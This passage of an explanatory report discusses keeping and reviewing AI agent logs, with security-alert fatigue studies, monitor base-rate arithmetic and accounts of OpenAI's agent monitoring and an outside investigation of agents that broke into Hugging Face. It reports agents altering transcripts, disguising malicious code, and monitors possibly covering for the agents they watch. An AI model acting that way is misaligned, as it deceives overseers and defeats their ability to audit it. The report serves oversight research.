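In an experiment published in 1965, Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, a patient's case history in four instalments and asked them the same 25 multiple-choice questions after each one. Their accuracy barely changed, from 26% to 28%, when guessing would have scored 20%, but their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. An investigator who reads more of an agent's log might similarly become more confident without becoming more accurate, particularly when trying to work out why the agent acted. However, Oskamp's participants had to infer their answers, whereas an investigator can often find out who received an email from a single entry.

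### Showing people less and keeping less

None of this means that a firm should delete records. Readers are overloaded by the material in front of them, and they never see most of an archive. In July 2026 Anthropic took only about a day to search its evaluation runs for break-ins. If it had kept only a tenth of those runs, its staff would have had less to search, but they would probably have missed most of the six runs involved in the break-ins.

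A firm whose staff can't find the records they need should have better search and triage. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' experiment, a lookup on named fields avoided the 78 false matches that a text search returned. Deleting most of a log would also reduce the number of matches, but the firm would need a rule that kept the correct record. It could use the same rule to filter search results instead, which would keep the log intact and let the firm correct the rule if it hid the wrong records.

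Keeping fewer records reduces the reading in some situations. In a lawsuit, a firm may have to search everything it holds, and lawyers may have to check the results before handing them over, so a larger archive can raise legal costs. Deletion also helps if the firm can't afford to index what it stores. Both are reasonable grounds for keeping less, but they depend on the firm's legal position and budget, and a finding that analysts feel swamped doesn't show that either one applies.

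### Alarms in security operations centres

Companies have faced a similar problem for years in their security operations centres, the teams that watch their networks for attacks. Software checks the logs against rules and raises an alarm when an entry matches one, and an analyst decides whether the alarm is real. If most alarms are false, analysts start to distrust them and respond more slowly, which security teams call alert fatigue.

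*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) begins with the 2013 attack on the US retailer Target, in which intruders installed malware to steal customers' card details. Target's new detection tool spotted the malware, and the company's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the paper's title is one analyst's estimate, not a measurement. Another practitioner reported that 50 of every 200 alerts were legitimate. The researchers recruited participants through senior managers, so the sample may not be typical.

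Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of the supposed false alarms to what one analyst called benign triggers, where the rule works correctly but the activity it detects has a legitimate explanation. For example, one customer sold furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The distinction between false alarms and benign triggers may help explain why an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found analysts fairly unconcerned about false alarms.

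Several analysts wanted more records of certain kinds. One team spent time on a flood of unfamiliar traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. Analysts who worked for outside clients couldn't always see the client's logs or network diagrams, which they needed to judge whether an alarm was real. The analysts had too many alarms, but deleting logs would have left them with even less context for judging them.

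*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reports measurements of the problem at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose security team has nine members. Over four years, the center's network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts, or between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. About 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. Benign triggers accounted for 49%, and failed attacks for at least another 27%. From 2020, software handled some alerts automatically. If the nine staff had divided even 24,000 alerts among themselves, each would have had about eleven seconds per alert in an eight-hour day.

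Many of those alerts repeated one another. In November 2021 an intruder took over a database server and used it to probe other machines. The monitor raised about 1,100 alerts, and 1,069 of them were about the same kind of login attempt. A tool that grouped similar alerts would have given an analyst a handful of items to read without discarding any records.

The network alerts could not detect four of the eleven successful attacks during those years, so a centre that kept only alert-related records would have had little evidence for investigating those four. Yang and colleagues also found that the team detected 66% of attacks on the day they happened, but investigations took 53 days on average. Transcripts kept for 30 days would expire partway through an investigation of that length unless the firm put a hold on them. The study covers one research centre with an unusually open network, so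 the proportions may be quite different elsewhere.

Analysts can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 analysts six real cases from their own centre, involving more than 30,000 logged events. The analysts' verdicts on whether the alarm was real were correct 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted how accurate an analyst's explanations were. Some participants complained of missing information, even though they had all the tools needed to find it.

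This was a small study at a single centre. Still, random guessing would get about half of these verdicts right, and an audit usually needs an explanation as well as a verdict. For example, a firm that tells a client its agent disclosed her address will also have to tell her how it happened.

Writing better rules is one way to reduce the load. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research that attributes much unnecessary work to unspecific rules. It also repeats a criticism of machine-learning filters as "end of pipe" solutions, which sort a mass of alerts that better rules might not have produced. For an office agent, a rule that flags every email containing the word "password" could be narrowed to flag only those that also go outside the company and contain a working credential. Reviewers would get fewer alarms, and the log would be just as complete.

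### A thousand false alarms

Monitoring AI agents involves the same arithmetic, because serious misconduct is rare and the number of runs can be enormous. Suppose a monitor checks ten million runs and wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless ones. Nearly all the runs are harmless, so

false alarms ≈ 10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000

The share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate, which is how common harmful runs are. The table assumes the monitor catches 80% of harmful runs.

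| Harmful runs in ten million | Caught | Missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 44% |

If ten runs were harmful, reviewers would open 126 alarms for every real one, even though the monitor is right about 99.99% of harmless runs. They might reasonably start to expect the next alarm to be false.

A thousand false alarms would take 500 hours to read at half an hour each, which is still manageable. But a firm that makes the monitor more sensitive to catch the remaining 20% will usually get more false alarms. If the rate rose to 1%, the 100,000 false alarms would take 50,000 hours to read, or about a year's work for 25 people. The amount of reading a firm can pay for therefore limits how sensitive its monitor can be.

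### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures of about this size in a post on how it monitors its internal coding agents for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the agent's users and developers intended. The monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking and read everything each agent saw and did, including the agent's written reasoning. It covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups. In five months it examined tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or roughly seven a day. OpenAI said the more serious cases went to human review within 30 minutes.

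Reviewing seven alerts a day would take one person less than four hours, at half an hour each. Even if all 1,000 alerts had been false, the false-alarm rate at that severity would have been at most about 0.01%. OpenAI's experience suggests that automated review can reduce a very large log to an amount people can read, without deleting the rest.

It is much harder to tell how much the monitor missed. The number of alerts doesn't show this, since a program that flagged seven runs a day at random would produce just as many. OpenAI said that its monitor flagged everything employees had independently reported, as well as behaviour they had not reported. But employees are most likely to report things that are visible or get in their way, and those may be the easiest for a monitor to catch. Even if employees had reported a random sample of, say, 20 bad runs and the monitor had caught them all, it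 could still be missing up to 14% of all bad runs (at 95% confidence).

If harmful runs are rare, people would have to read a very large random sample of unflagged runs to learn whether the monitor misses any. If it had missed 100 harmful runs in ten million, they would need to read about 300,000 unflagged runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Planting harmful runs and counting how many the monitor flags is more practical, although the result applies only to the kinds of misconduct the testers thought of.

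The 99.9% refers to the coding agents used inside the company, while the break-ins that OpenAI disclosed later in the year came from training and evaluation runs. A monitor built on the same model as the agents it watches may also share their blind spots or even cover for them, so it would be safer to use monitors built on several different models. A quick review also doesn't guarantee a good decision. On June 27, as described earlier, OpenAI's responders connected an alert with the agents' notes, but the evaluation went on.

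### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the agents that broke into Hugging Face was also a test of how well outsiders can review a very large log. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits in July and August (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They used roughly $400,000 in free API credits, mostly to have agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read this material.

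Three people could not have read the transcripts themselves. Most were very long, and many ran to several million tokens. If the average was two million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each transcript. Reading all of them would take that person 65 years at 2,000 hours a year.

The credits came to about $300 per transcript, which paid for many passes over the material. Storing a two-million-token transcript for a year would cost about 4.5 cents at the price used earlier for Alibaba's traces, so reading it cost nearly 7,000 times as much as storing it for a year.

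The investigators' conclusions also depended on which transcripts they had. For most of the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the investigators took 100 random messages and tried to find the run that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

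For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a plain text search for the place where the agents posted their messages. Wijk and colleagues then drew another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a particular agent. They estimate that they had slightly over 90% of the activity.

This is a strong argument for keeping full text and searching it again. OpenAI's staff knew a good deal about the intrusion when they chose the first set of transcripts, but they still left out most of the activity. They could correct the mistake because the other transcripts still existed a month after the attack. If OpenAI had kept only the runs that looked relevant in July, the investigators could have used the messages to work out how much was missing, but they couldn't have recovered it.

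The larger set changed what they found as well as how sure they were of it. Only on the third visit did they discover that agents had altered parts of at least 96 of the transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. (OpenAI's statement that its monitors' logs were unaffected may refer to different logs.)

A timestamp on each action would have taken up a few bytes and saved Wijk and colleagues some work. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the date and time. When they tested the method on known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was off by about nine hours.

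### When AI agents do most of the reading

The investigators write in the report's limitations section that they had to delegate heavily to "often-unreliable AI agents". One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and they didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but a message or a fragment of reasoning was often hard to understand without a lot of context.

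The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent to look again, it suggested that the first summary might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the submission.

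GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Most of the others ran on an internal OpenAI model. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them in its analysis, but they say they might not have noticed if it had.

The investigators still had a great deal to read after delegating the transcripts to agents. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, each for a particular kind of behaviour, and for three of them had no time to read or use much of the analysis. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but say an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

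More time or better software wouldn't have removed every limit on what the investigators could examine. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary published under the same title, notes that the agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how well the company's safeguards had worked and how it had conducted its own investigation. The investigators took no payment apart from the credits. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

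### Tests of automated log reading

In 2025, language models did badly on tests of this work. *TRAIL* (2025) presents 148 long agent traces in which people had marked the errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), the traces contain 841 errors, or nearly six each, sorted into more than 20 categories such as planning mistakes and misuse of tools. The benchmark measures how well a model finds an error's location, identifies its category, and does both together. An investigator may care only about the location, so a low combined score can understate a model's usefulness.

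Who&When, a benchmark Zhang, Yin and colleagues released the same year, uses a simpler task. Each log records a team of agents failing at a task, and the model has to name the agent responsible and the step where things went wrong. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time. That might help a developer decide which agent to look at first, but an auditor could not rely on it to assign blame.

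The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, also from 2025, had more success with a different task. Kapoor and colleagues collected 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks and used language models to search the logs for behaviour that the scores didn't reveal. They found agents that looked up the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and agents that misused credit cards when booking flights. A researcher needs to confirm only a few hits to learn that such behaviour exists, so the method can be useful even if it misses most cases, but it can't show that a behaviour never happened.

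The 2025 scores probably understate what current models can do, because models have improved a great deal since then. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* again uses TRAIL as a test, and notes that the coding traces are much longer than the research traces and contain more tool calls per task, which makes it harder to fit a trace into a model's context and find the error.

Wijk and colleagues' work gives some idea of how a 2026 model performs on real logs. Their agents did well on questions with definite, checkable answers, such as which run had written a given message, but were much less dependable at judging what was important or whether an action was deceptive. Dai and colleagues' experiments point the same way, since model readers did much worse than a mechanical comparison with a second record. A firm can probably already use models to find records if it checks the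 results, but it shouldn't accept a model's statement that nothing is wrong.

### What better automated readers would change

If automated review becomes reliable, unread records will be worth more. A firm could get a dependable answer to a new question from three-year-old transcripts without hiring dozens of people to read them. Keeping the text now would also let the firm review it later with tools that don't exist yet.

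Even with very good automated readers, cost would still be an obstacle. Ten million transcripts, each 100,000 tokens long, contain a trillion tokens in total. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, reading them all once would cost $1 million, while storing the text without repetition would cost about $22,000 a year at the earlier price. Good indexing would therefore still be useful. If an index could first narrow the search to 1% of the runs, reading those would cost $10,000.

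Reliable review could also weaken the case for long archives, because more incidents would come to light while a 30-day buffer still held the full text. The long archive would then mainly help with questions nobody had thought to give the monitor. Better readers would also make the archive more dangerous to the people it describes. A thief who steals five years of transcripts today has to search them for something valuable, but with a good enough model he could quickly get a list of every client's illnesses and debts.

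If automated review stays unreliable, a firm will get more from exact fields and human sampling. Staff can look up who received an email without asking a model to interpret the run. Suppose two reviewers spend an hour on each run, together read 3,000 randomly chosen runs a year, and find no serious faults. The true rate of serious faults is then probably below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 10,000 faulty runs in ten million.

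An investigator can still use an archive too large for anyone to read in full to look into a complaint about a particular run. When a client quotes the email that disclosed her address, an investigator who can look up that email in the index has only one transcript to read. Reading even a long transcript takes about five hours.
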